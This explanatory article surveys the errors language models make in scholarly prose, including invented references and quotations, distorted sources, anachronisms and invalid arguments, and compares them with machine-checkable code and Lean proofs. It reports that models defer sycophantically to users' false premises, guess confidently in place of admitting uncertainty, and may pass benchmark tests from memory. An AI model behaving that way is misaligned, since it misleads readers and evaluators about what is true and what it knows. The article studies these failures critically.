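# Kinds of errors large language models make in conceptual and scholarly text

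## What counts as an error in scholarly and conceptual text

A large language model (from here on, a model) is a computer system trained first to continue text and then to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Students and researchers ask models for literature reviews, historical summaries and philosophical essays. The text they get usually reads well, but some of it is wrong.

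Scholarly text makes claims about sources, evidence or earlier work, and readers expect it to cite them. Conceptual text rests mainly on argument and definition, because no experiment or calculation will settle its claims. An essay on free will is often both. A faulty paragraph about John Locke doesn't crash or fail a test, as faulty code tends to, so readers have to know what counts as an error before they can find one.

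### How a model produces text

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word by processing a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) describes this process. Training gives each word a set of coordinates, like latitude and longitude but in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. "Dog" and "cat" might share coordinates on a dimension for being animate and differ on one for the noises they make, so "dogs bark" is a likely sequence and "cats bark" is not. To write, the model works out which words are likely to follow the text so far, picks one with a little randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The dog barks at the", it may add "cat" or "postman".

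No step in this loop checks the finished sentence against the facts. Many of the sentences are still true, because true statements are often the more common ones in the training text, which names Paris as the capital of France far more often than Berlin. Problems begin where the training text has little on a subject. A reference has a regular form (surname, year, title, journal), and a model can fill in that form whether or not a matching article exists. Furze, who writes about AI in education, observes in the 2026 essay *Problem Patterns in AI* that an invented citation has the same statistical shape as a real one.

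A model's fluency depends on patterns that are common throughout its training text, but the truth of a particular claim may depend on a detail that appears there once or never. In human authors, fluency and accuracy are loosely connected, because it normally takes years of reading to write smoothly about a subject like medieval logic. Readers can reasonably infer that reading from a person's smooth prose, but not from a model's.

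Fisher's own test shows how much detail ChatGPT can invent. In October 2023 she asked it to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. The reply included a date (summer 1992), a garden party, photographers and a good-natured smile. In November, ChatGPT answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record, though Fisher adds that other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts.

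In the second stage of training, people compare or score answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers that score well. *Amplifying Limitations, Harms and Risks of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the purpose as aligning the output with human preferences, which is a different target from accuracy, even if the two often coincide. Furze cites research in which this training rewards agreement with the user and sometimes length. Early experiments in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) showed one effect of this training. When a prompt credited a text to the wrong author and asked for a description, models tended to write the description without correcting the mistake, though less often when the mistake was a large one. Wyatt's *Output first* quotes OpenAI researchers who argued in 2025 that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting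 uncertainty. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing can only help.

Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database or the web and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. This should make invented references rarer, because real ones are at hand. But unless the system simply reproduces a passage, the model still composes the sentence about the source word by word and can misreport the source. Furze also points to evidence that models use material in the middle of a long input least reliably. Retrieval may therefore change the mix of errors as well as their number, with fewer citations to works that do not exist and a larger share to real works that do not support the claim.

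### Five things a text can fail against

It is useful to sort errors by the standard the text fails to meet, because a checker then knows where to look. All the examples in the table, including the article and the survey, are invented.

| The text fails against | What has gone wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The record | The work, the words or the event never existed | "Pellworth's article 'Nine Theories of Apology' (2011) settled the matter." There is no such article. |
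| The source | The source is real but says something else | A survey of 60 first-year students at one college found that those who kept a reading diary remembered more of a novel. The text cites it for "diaries improve memory". |
| The period | The claim does not fit its time | "In 1640 the parish physician traced the fever to bacteria in the well." |
| The argument | The conclusion does not follow | "Every promise creates an obligation. Nora has an obligation to her brother. So she must have promised him something." |
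| The question | Something needed is missing, or the text answers another question | A user asks whether a promise made under threat is binding. The text explains, correctly, why promises bind and never mentions threats. |

The record here includes more than library catalogues. A quotation that appears nowhere in the cited book is an error against the record, and so is the claim about John Major's pond. An error against the source distorts the content of a real source. The diary example is an overgeneralisation, which restates a limited finding as a broad one, and it is easy to miss because the reference itself is correct.

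The checking required varies considerably from row to row. A catalogue search will usually expose Pellworth, but the error in the diary claim shows only when somebody reads the survey. Catching the physician's bacteria requires knowing when people began to think in those terms. Nora's case can be checked from the text alone. In the case of the threatened promise, no particular passage can be marked as wrong, so a reader who has forgotten the question, or does not know what a good answer would contain, may find the text entirely satisfactory. Overshadowing, in which a model gives the standard answer to a familiar question although the question has changed, also belongs in this row.

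Sycophancy, the habit of adjusting an answer to agree with the user, has no row because it is a cause of errors, not a kind of error. It can lead to an invented reference or a bad argument. A single sentence can belong in several rows. For example, if the text had cited a real history of medicine for the claim about the physician, and the book mentioned no such man, the sentence would belong in three.

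### Other ways of sorting

Furze uses seven headings: truth, faithfulness, reasoning, judgement, knowledge, communication and aesthetic. These overlap heavily with the five rows. Truth problems are mostly errors against the record, reasoning problems are errors of argument, and faithfulness problems are either distorted sources or ignored instructions. Judgement problems, such as treating every point as equally important, are mostly cases of answering the question badly. Communication and aesthetic problems (padding, flat prose, a slide that looks wrong) fall outside the five rows, since a tedious paragraph may be correct. Anachronism has no separate heading, which is reasonable for an account of everyday use but would be awkward for a historian. Martin-Boyle and colleagues, by contrast, derived their list of errors from experts.

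*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) instead reduces many failures to a single one. For any prompt *h*, it compares P_AI(*h*), the collection of propositions the model's answer asserts, with P_human(*h*), the collection a person would derive from the relevant documents. The answer fails if P_AI(*h*) contains any proposition that is missing from P_human(*h*). By this criterion, a chatbot fails if it gets a company's refund policy wrong, and the paper treats it as the same structural failure when a chatbot with only customer-service documents to draw on answers an unrelated question from its general training.

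The definition is simple and covers many errors, but only errors of addition. An answer that leaves out the decisive objection passes because it asserts nothing it shouldn't, and even an empty answer would pass. The definition also depends on an agreed set of documents from which the right propositions follow. A company has such a set, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for an essay on personal identity.

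In a June 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, Harry Collins, Simon Thorne, Paul Newbury and Rob Evans sort failures by cause into 13 kinds and give an example of each. Three are failures of reflexivity, four concern the way models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Reflexivity here involves judging one's own expertise before making a claim. People do this, but models do not, according to Collins and Thorne (2026) in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The four authors hope the list is exhaustive but invite additions.

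They attribute all 13 mainly to where models get their information. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), the university's summary of the work, explains the idea. People acquire knowledge through upbringing, schooling and life in communities, and in doing so develop what the researchers call a "classroom sensibility", a sense of whether information is reliable, whether the evidence is enough, and when to admit that they don't know. Models train on text without that history and instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to produce an answer even without a reliable basis for one.

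An example of each failure shows that it happens, but not how often, and is only weak evidence that all 13 share a cause. The response imperative has at least one rival explanation, the OpenAI researchers' point about guessing. Developers could test the two explanations by changing the scoring so that "I don't know" beat a wrong guess, while leaving the sources of information as they were. If invented answers then became rare, the lack of a human upbringing would look less important for that failure, and if they persisted, the explanation from Collins and his co-authors would look stronger.

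Sorting errors by cause is also of little help to someone checking a suspect text. A reference to a non-existent article looks the same, and is checked the same way, whether it came from poor reflexivity or a technical slip. Knowing the causes does help predict where errors will be common. Collins and Thorne argue that new scientific knowledge takes shape largely in conversation within closed groups of experts, well before much of it reaches print, and that models, which draw on written text, are therefore unreliable in the early stages of a subject. If that is right, a model's summary of a live research dispute deserves more suspicion than its summary of a textbook topic.

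### The dispute over "hallucination"

Model output that is plausible but false or unsupported is commonly called "hallucination". OpenAI's 2025 definition, which Wyatt quotes, covers cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". This includes errors against the record and many errors against the source. It doesn't fit the threatened promise example well, because every sentence in that answer was true. Furze makes the same complaint from everyday experience, arguing that padding, lost nuance and overstated certainty are all faults, but that calling them hallucinations makes the word too broad to be useful.

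The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater raised a more basic objection to the word "hallucination" in their 2024 article "ChatGPT is bullshit". They argued that to hallucinate is to misperceive, and models do not perceive anything. Nor did they consider a false output an unusual malfunction, because the same process produces both true and false sentences. They also thought the word suggested the wrong remedy. If the system were misperceiving its sources, the solution would be to connect it to real ones, but they held that attempts to do this had failed.

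Hicks and his co-authors take their alternative from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars from bullshitters. A liar cares what the truth is and avoids telling it, while a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Hicks and his co-authors call bullshit "hard" when the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his aims, and "soft" when he doesn't. They argue that models produce at least soft bullshit, because a model without intentions can't intend to tell the truth, and if a model does have intentions, the way developers build it means that it aims to sound like a person.

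Fisher agrees with much of this but doubts that Frankfurt's account transfers so easily. Indifference may be a state of mind, and models may not have states of mind. Even if indifference is only the absence of an attitude, bullshitting requires a speaker who says something, and a model may not say anything, just as wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees does not. She therefore proposes a replacement, "mindless bullshitting", which means issuing content in response to a request for facts without having assessed that content as true or false. This definition depends on whether the system contains a checking procedure. A model that generates freely is bullshitting, but one that checks its draft against outside sources, or passes on a retrieved statement, is not, even if the output is false or the sources are poor.

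David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan prefer to judge the text a model produces. According to Wyatt's summary of their 2025 reply, they argue that the account by Hicks and his co-authors has the odd result that everything a model writes is bullshit, including a sharp and accurate referee report on a draft article. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. By this test, a list of five non-existent articles is bullshit, but the referee report is not. Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that the original case has implausible implications, that the earlier replies do not fully meet it on its own terms, and that the rhetoric of bullshit does harm in education policy.

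The argument about process matters less for finding errors than its intensity suggests. "Bullshit", as Hicks and his co-authors use the word, applies equally to the true and false sentences in a paragraph, so it is a reason to check all of them but doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Fisher's version has the same limit, because it describes the system rather than any particular sentence. Wyatt's test does distinguish between outputs, but it uses one word for everything from fabrication to vagueness. "Hallucination" is probably too well established to replace, and it does little harm as long as nobody assumes it covers every kind of error.

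### Errors and minority readings

Experts disagree about many conceptual claims, and a text is not wrong merely because it takes the minority view. The dispute over Frankfurt's account of bullshit illustrates the difference between a minority view and an error. In the standard summary, which Fisher takes from the philosopher Andreas Stokke, Frankfurt's bullshitter intends to deceive the audience into thinking that he is not bullshitting, and bullshitting is incompatible with lying.

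If a model writes that Frankfurt's bullshitter need not intend to deceive anyone, it contradicts the standard summary. But this is a defensible reading, because it has published defenders and, as Hicks and his co-authors point out, some of Frankfurt's own examples seem to lack the intention. Whether a claim is an error also depends on whose view the text says it is. If the model writes that Frankfurt regarded lying as a form of bullshitting, that is an error against the source, since on the standard summary he held the opposite. But if the model says in its own voice that a person can lie and bullshit at the same time, it is taking a respectable position, since later philosophers have offered counterexamples to all of Frankfurt's conditions.

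A text can be faulty even when its reading is defensible. If the essay presents the first claim as common knowledge about Frankfurt, it omits something the reader needs and doesn't adequately answer the question.

It can be hard to tell a minority view from a view that no specialist takes seriously. Collins and Thorne describe how Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor that attacked the standard design of the detectors. One of them called it professionally done, with clear figures and equations that the author mostly explained. They still recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations formed a closed circle, and the paper made a type of anti-relativity argument that the field had long ago abandoned. Little of this is visible to an outsider, or to a reader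 who judges the text by its prose. Such recognition is probably a weaker guide in philosophy, which has less consensus and fewer settled results than physics.

A rough test for an error is whether the rival camps would both reject the sentence. Fisher and Hicks disagree about what indifference requires, but presumably neither would accept that Frankfurt equated bullshitting with lying. The test favors existing readings, and a new reading may be right although nobody yet holds it, so a checker should ask for evidence before calling it a mistake. The test doesn't apply to the case of Nora and her brother, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on what the camps believe. It also leaves some sentences that one competent reader will mark as errors and another will not, so two careful experts can report different error counts for the same philosophical essay while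 agreeing about every reference in it.

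## Why code and mathematics can be checked by machine and most prose cannot

A mechanical check is a procedure that accepts or rejects an output without human judgement. Programmers and mathematicians relied on such checks long before language models, and developers now run them on what models write. Three common ones are the unit test, the type checker and the proof assistant. They differ even on a small task, such as writing a program to find the median of a list of numbers (the middle number when the list is sorted).

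### What each check accepts and rejects

In a unit test, the computer runs a program on an input and compares the output with the one the programmer expects. Suppose a model writes a program to find the median, but the program picks the middle item without sorting the list first. It passes a test on the list 1, 2, 3, where it correctly returns 2, but fails on 3, 1, 2, where it returns 1 instead of 2. A programmer who wrote only the first test would accept the faulty program, because a pass shows only that the program works on the inputs tested.

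A type checker examines code without running it. It checks that each part of a program handles the kind of data it should, such as numbers or text, and rejects code that mixes them up. It would reject a median program that returned the word "two" where the programmer had specified a number, but it would accept the median program that doesn't sort, because the result is still a number even when it is wrong.

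A proof assistant takes a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Lean is the proof assistant in most of the cases below. In Lean, one can state that the program returns the median of every list with an odd number of items. That statement is false for the faulty program, so nobody could prove it. However, Lean users can leave a step unproved with the keyword "sorry" or add assumptions of their own, so a careful reader looks for both before trusting a finished proof.

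Each of these checks compares the output with something a person or a model wrote earlier: an expected result, a declared type or a formal statement. If that earlier text is wrong, the check can reject good work or accept bad work.

### A bug, a gap and a misreading

Prose has no close equivalent to the automatic checks available for code and mathematics. A student might ask a model for an essay on René Descartes and get one that presents him as a sceptic who thought we can know nothing. The essay supports this with quotations from the first of his six *Meditations*, where he doubts his senses and imagines a powerful deceiver. The quotations are accurate, but the essay misreads Descartes, who raises those doubts in order to overcome them and thinks he has done so by the end of the book.

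| | Program bug | Gap in a proof | Misreading of a philosopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a mechanical check exist? | Yes, if someone has written good tests | Yes, once someone has put the proof into a formal language | No |
| Can a checker locate the error? | Often to a line of code | Usually to a step | Sometimes to a sentence, but it may run through the whole text |
| Does failure show itself? | Often, as a crash or an odd result | Rarely in a written proof, always in a formal one | No |
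| Do experts agree on the right answer? | Usually, if the task is clear | Usually, once someone points out the gap | On plain misstatements, but less on interpretation |
| Can the check train a model? | Yes, cheaply | Yes, for formal proofs | Only through human ratings or an imitation of them |

Software can confirm that the quotations appear in the *Meditations* and check whether a cited article exists. But finding the quotations doesn't show whether Descartes held the view he was describing. The error is also hard to locate, because the only false sentence in the essay may be its thesis, and a reader needs the other five *Meditations* to see that it is false.

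A gap in a written proof, like an error in prose, doesn't cause a crash the way a bug in code can. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Code can also fail silently. The faulty median program returns 1 for the list 3, 1, 2 without an error message.

Mathematicians agree more than philosophers do, but they also tolerate errors. Tanswell and Berg discuss the classification of finite simple groups in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. The proof runs to thousands of pages across many publications, and even the mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors. They accept it because they think experts could easily correct the errors without substantial new mathematics. Specialists would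 probably agree about the Descartes essay as well, but they would agree much less about questions such as whether Frankfurt's bullshitter must intend to deceive, which the previous section discussed.

### Why a cheap check improves the model

The last row of the table helps to explain why models tend to be better at some kinds of work than others. A developer who wants a model to write better programs can proceed like this:

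1. Collect a large number of programming tasks, each with tests.
2. Have the model attempt each task many times. Its attempts will vary.
3. Run the tests on every attempt and record which ones pass.
4. Adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the passing attempts.
5. Repeat with the adjusted model and harder tasks.

No person has to read the attempts, so the developer can run a great many. The same loop works for formal proofs, with Lean in place of the tests. In a July 2025 forum discussion (Lean community, 2025), Justin Asher described how research groups had automatically translated many problems into Lean and trained models on them, much as AlphaZero learned Go. He added that newer systems write Lean directly and can check each step as they go.

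The Descartes essay runs into difficulty at step 3. If a specialist needs 20 minutes to judge one essay, judging a thousand attempts at a single question will take over 330 hours, or about eight working weeks. A second specialist may also give different marks, in which case the model is partly learning one person's taste. Developers can train another model to imitate the specialists and grade in their place. This is fast, but the grading model will miss the errors the specialists miss, and probably others too.

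Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics, because training depends heavily on abundant data and reliable feedback. They also had experts rate philosophical and similar arguments. The experts' ratings were noisy enough that they estimate even ideal ratings would score only about 85 out of 100 against them.

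As evidence that models are weaker on such tasks, Cooper and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps using software). METR's *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026 found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. METR described agents as exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify and an agent can easily try many approaches. It based this description on publicly reported anecdotes, which it considered consistent with its own results from a test called MirrorCode.

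Easy checks may produce this pattern by improving training, but they may also help the agent while it works. An agent that can easily check its work can discard whatever fails and try again, so it would do better on checkable problems even if its training had favoured no particular subject. Both explanations are reasons for caution about prose, where the agent has no such check in training or while writing.

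### When the tests are wrong

Code is easier to check than prose, but the tests can be faulty. OpenAI found this in two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Each task in SWE-bench Verified combines a problem that users reported in an open-source Python project with the tests from the human programmers' fix. A model sees the report and the code but not the tests. It succeeds only if the new tests pass and the tests for the rest of the program still pass. Experts had already vetted the set in 2024, when three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks and 500 were kept.

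OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned, and another 5.1% had other problems.

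One task was to write a program that reads a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another case, the human programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so a model that fixed only the described bug would fail.

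Such tests reject good work. The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was less likely to find tests that accept bad work. It also found that every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so a model might pass a test from memory.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and audited it in July 2026. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

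This time the reviewers also found tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and their supervisor chose it in 4.1%. If a developer used tests like these in training, the model would get the same reward for an incomplete fix as for a complete one. Deciding whether a test is fair also takes judgement, and the gap between 200 and 249 shows that careful reviewers don't fully agree. Still, code has an advantage over prose here, because once someone has repaired a test, it works on every later attempt without further work.

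### When the proof and the paper differ

Lean's rules are much stricter than a set of tests, but a formal proof can still prove something other than what the mathematician meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which has gone unproved for centuries, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model translates this into Lean but mistakenly defines "prime" as any whole number above 1. The statement becomes trivial, since 10 is 2 plus 8 and every other case works the same way. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who read the definition and knew what a prime is would notice the mistake.

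A formal proof can also establish the right statement without showing that the accompanying written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but their proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the faulty version gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. They asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean. It returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the written proof was correct.

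The same paper examines a much larger example. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a written proof along with Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues found that the proof and the code don't match. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the nearest Lean version needs five, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

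Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. So the theorem may well be true. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative lemma in other work is relying on something Lean hasn't verified.

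Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their argument concerns the worst case, and many individual translations may be faithful. Someone still has to check the translation, which is similar to checking an essay's interpretation of Descartes.

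### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. It claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 it reported on and special cases for another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and these need a different kind of checking from the rest.

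For the formalised results, Lean has checked each step of the proofs. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems, and as of 10 October nobody had done this, according to Leech and colleagues. Readers who want to use the written papers also need to know whether those papers follow the Lean proofs. For the unformalised results, someone has to check the argument itself, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of these results might contain errors.

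Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and updating a citation. Lean reliably catches errors like a wrong sign, provided that the formal proof follows the written one.

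The figure of three withdrawals out of 722 reflects only what people had found within a day, so it should not be read as an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

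Lean can check the proofs in a mathematics paper but not its scholarly claims, such as whether an idea is new, so a paper can get these wrong even if its theorems are correct. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents a Lean proof for each. Experts who read the papers told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without citing it properly. They also thought this contradicted OpenAI's statement that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

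### A physics paper with a disputed concept

Physics papers often combine a calculation with a claim about what the calculation means. In 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced that he had published the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from a language model, GPT-5. The article appeared in the journal *Physics Letters B*.

The article is about whether quantum mechanics could be nonlinear without conflicting with special relativity. Ordinary quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that a system that starts in a combination of two states evolves into the same combination of what each state would have become separately. A nonlinear theory gives up this rule, which might let people send signals faster than light. GPT-5 suggested using the Tomonaga–Schwinger formalism, a way of writing quantum theory that allows different observers to divide space and time differently.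 The article uses it to derive conditions that a modified theory must meet to be consistent with relativity.

A colleague of Hsu's criticised the article in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). At first he accepted the mathematics and complained that the question was old, since Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski had shown in 1990 that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics allow faster-than-light signals. On a closer look, he added the more serious objection that the conditions detect nonlocal theories, in which what happens in one place directly affects another place far away. In his view, a nonlinear but local theory would pass, and a theory that is both nonlinear and nonlocal would fail only because it is nonlocal. If he is right, the calculation is correct but the conditions don't test what the article is about.

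Hsu replied in a comment, pointing to a nonlinear model by Kaplan and Rajendran, who believe it escapes the 1990 argument. The model fails the article's conditions, Hsu wrote, so the conditions may be more powerful than his critic thinks. He granted that the older results make nonlinearity look very hard to accommodate. But he thought the question deserved another look using quantum field theory, because researchers still propose nonlinear models and true impossibility proofs are notoriously hard to find in physics.

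This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the question was old. It is a weaker answer to the objection about nonlocality, because Kaplan and Rajendran's model might fail the conditions for some reason other than being nonlinear. A good test would be whether a local, nonlinear theory that both sides agree conflicts with relativity meets the article's conditions. If it did, the critic would be right.

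Lean could, in principle, verify that the conditions follow from the article's assumptions, and it would accept that derivation regardless of who is right about the concept. It could also verify that a particular local, nonlinear theory meets the conditions, but someone would first have to realise that this statement needed checking. The critic missed the problem on his first reading, and none of the models he gave the article to identified it.

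## Invented references and quotations

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, or a real work with some of its details invented. Language models produce such references and authors publish them, even though references are easier to check mechanically than anything else in scholarly prose, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't. Models also invent quotations, which are harder to check because no catalogue lists everything a person has said or written.

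Pellworth's "Nine Theories of Apology", from the earlier table of examples, is a wholly invented work. A citation that dates Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* to 1869 instead of 1859 has one altered detail, and a reader who looks it up will still find the book. Many cases fall between these two. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT named the right university but gave the year as 2002 and the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles are plausible for a computer scientist with Kalai's interests. A search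 for any of them would find nothing, but a search for the author would lead to the real dissertation.

### How a model comes to invent a reference

Kalai and three co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, explain such answers in two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, a model easily learns the regular form of a citation, but some facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model can get the birthday right only if the training text contains it. Volume and page numbers are similar.

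The formal argument compares writing with sorting. Suppose someone takes a collection of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors, and sorts them by the probability the model gives to each. Statements above a certain probability go in the "valid" pile and the rest in the "error" pile. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and the cut-off for sorting is a probability of 1/E. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text and is usually small after the first stage. For a birthday, E is 364 and V is 2, because "I don't know" also counts as valid. If the training text never mentions the birthday, sorting may be no better than chance, with an error rate of 50%. Before subtracting δ,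 the formula then gives 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, which means over 99% of the model's answers will be wrong.

A related result estimates how common such gaps are. In a simplified setting where the facts follow no pattern, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that many items seen only once suggest many more that the sample missed. Someone who has noted down 1,000 citations, 200 of which occurred only once, can estimate that about one in five of the next citations will be new to her.

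References fit this setting only in part, because an author's name suggests a field and a decade, which lets a model do better than chance. The 20% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to bibliographies. The result does predict that models will invent more references on obscure subjects, and experiments support this. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that Linardon and colleagues found GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Naser also asked ten models for "recent and influential" references and for "seminal and foundational" ones. All ten invented more when asked for recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points, probably because it appears less often in training text.

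Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, found that models can give more wrong answers when they have a little information about a paper than when they have none. They tested models on real papers with fewer than 50 citations and on titles the researchers had invented. The models answered wrongly more often about the real papers and declined to answer more often about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because an obscure paper, unlike an invented one, leaves some trace in the training text, which gives a guess a chance of being right.

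### Why later training leaves the guess in place

The second stage of training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this because it treats a blank like a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

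Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and state in the question that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the 10% guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is still worth giving, since it earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which does not match its own formula.)

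*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, uses the correct penalty and adds an experiment. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions and told them how wrong answers and abstentions would be scored. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

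This is good evidence that the models were overconfident and that ordinary scoring hides it, but weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody retrained a model under the new scoring. Collins and his co-authors' rival explanation, that models lack the upbringing that teaches people when to admit ignorance, could therefore still be right. The argument also doesn't show that invention is unavoidable. A system that answers from a fixed list of known facts and otherwise says "I don't know" will never invent anything, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point about models that abstain when uncertain.

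A request for references may encourage guessing. If a user asks for ten articles and the model can supply only four real ones, a list of four can look like a failure to follow instructions. Naser also gave his ten models the same topics without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. He concludes that asking for references causes models to invent them. That seems too strong, because a model could respond that it has no suitable references.

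### How often models do it

Naser collected 69,557 references from the ten models and looked them up in three scholarly databases. The share he classed as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). GPT-5-mini also gave only 3,555 references, while eight of the other models gave between about 6,800 and 9,000 each, so its rate may be lower partly because it stopped sooner. These rates are probably a little high, because a follow-up check found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented references were real. Naser also chose models that could answer without a search tool, and many of them were small, cheap versions.

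Web search helps considerably. In the research part of HalluHard, models answered questions based on scientific papers and had to cite a source for each factual claim. Another model then looked up the sources, and Fan and colleagues counted a reference failure when the work did not exist or its details were wrong.

| Model | Reference failures without search | Reference failures with search |
|---|---|---|
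| GPT-5.2 (thinking mode) | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% |

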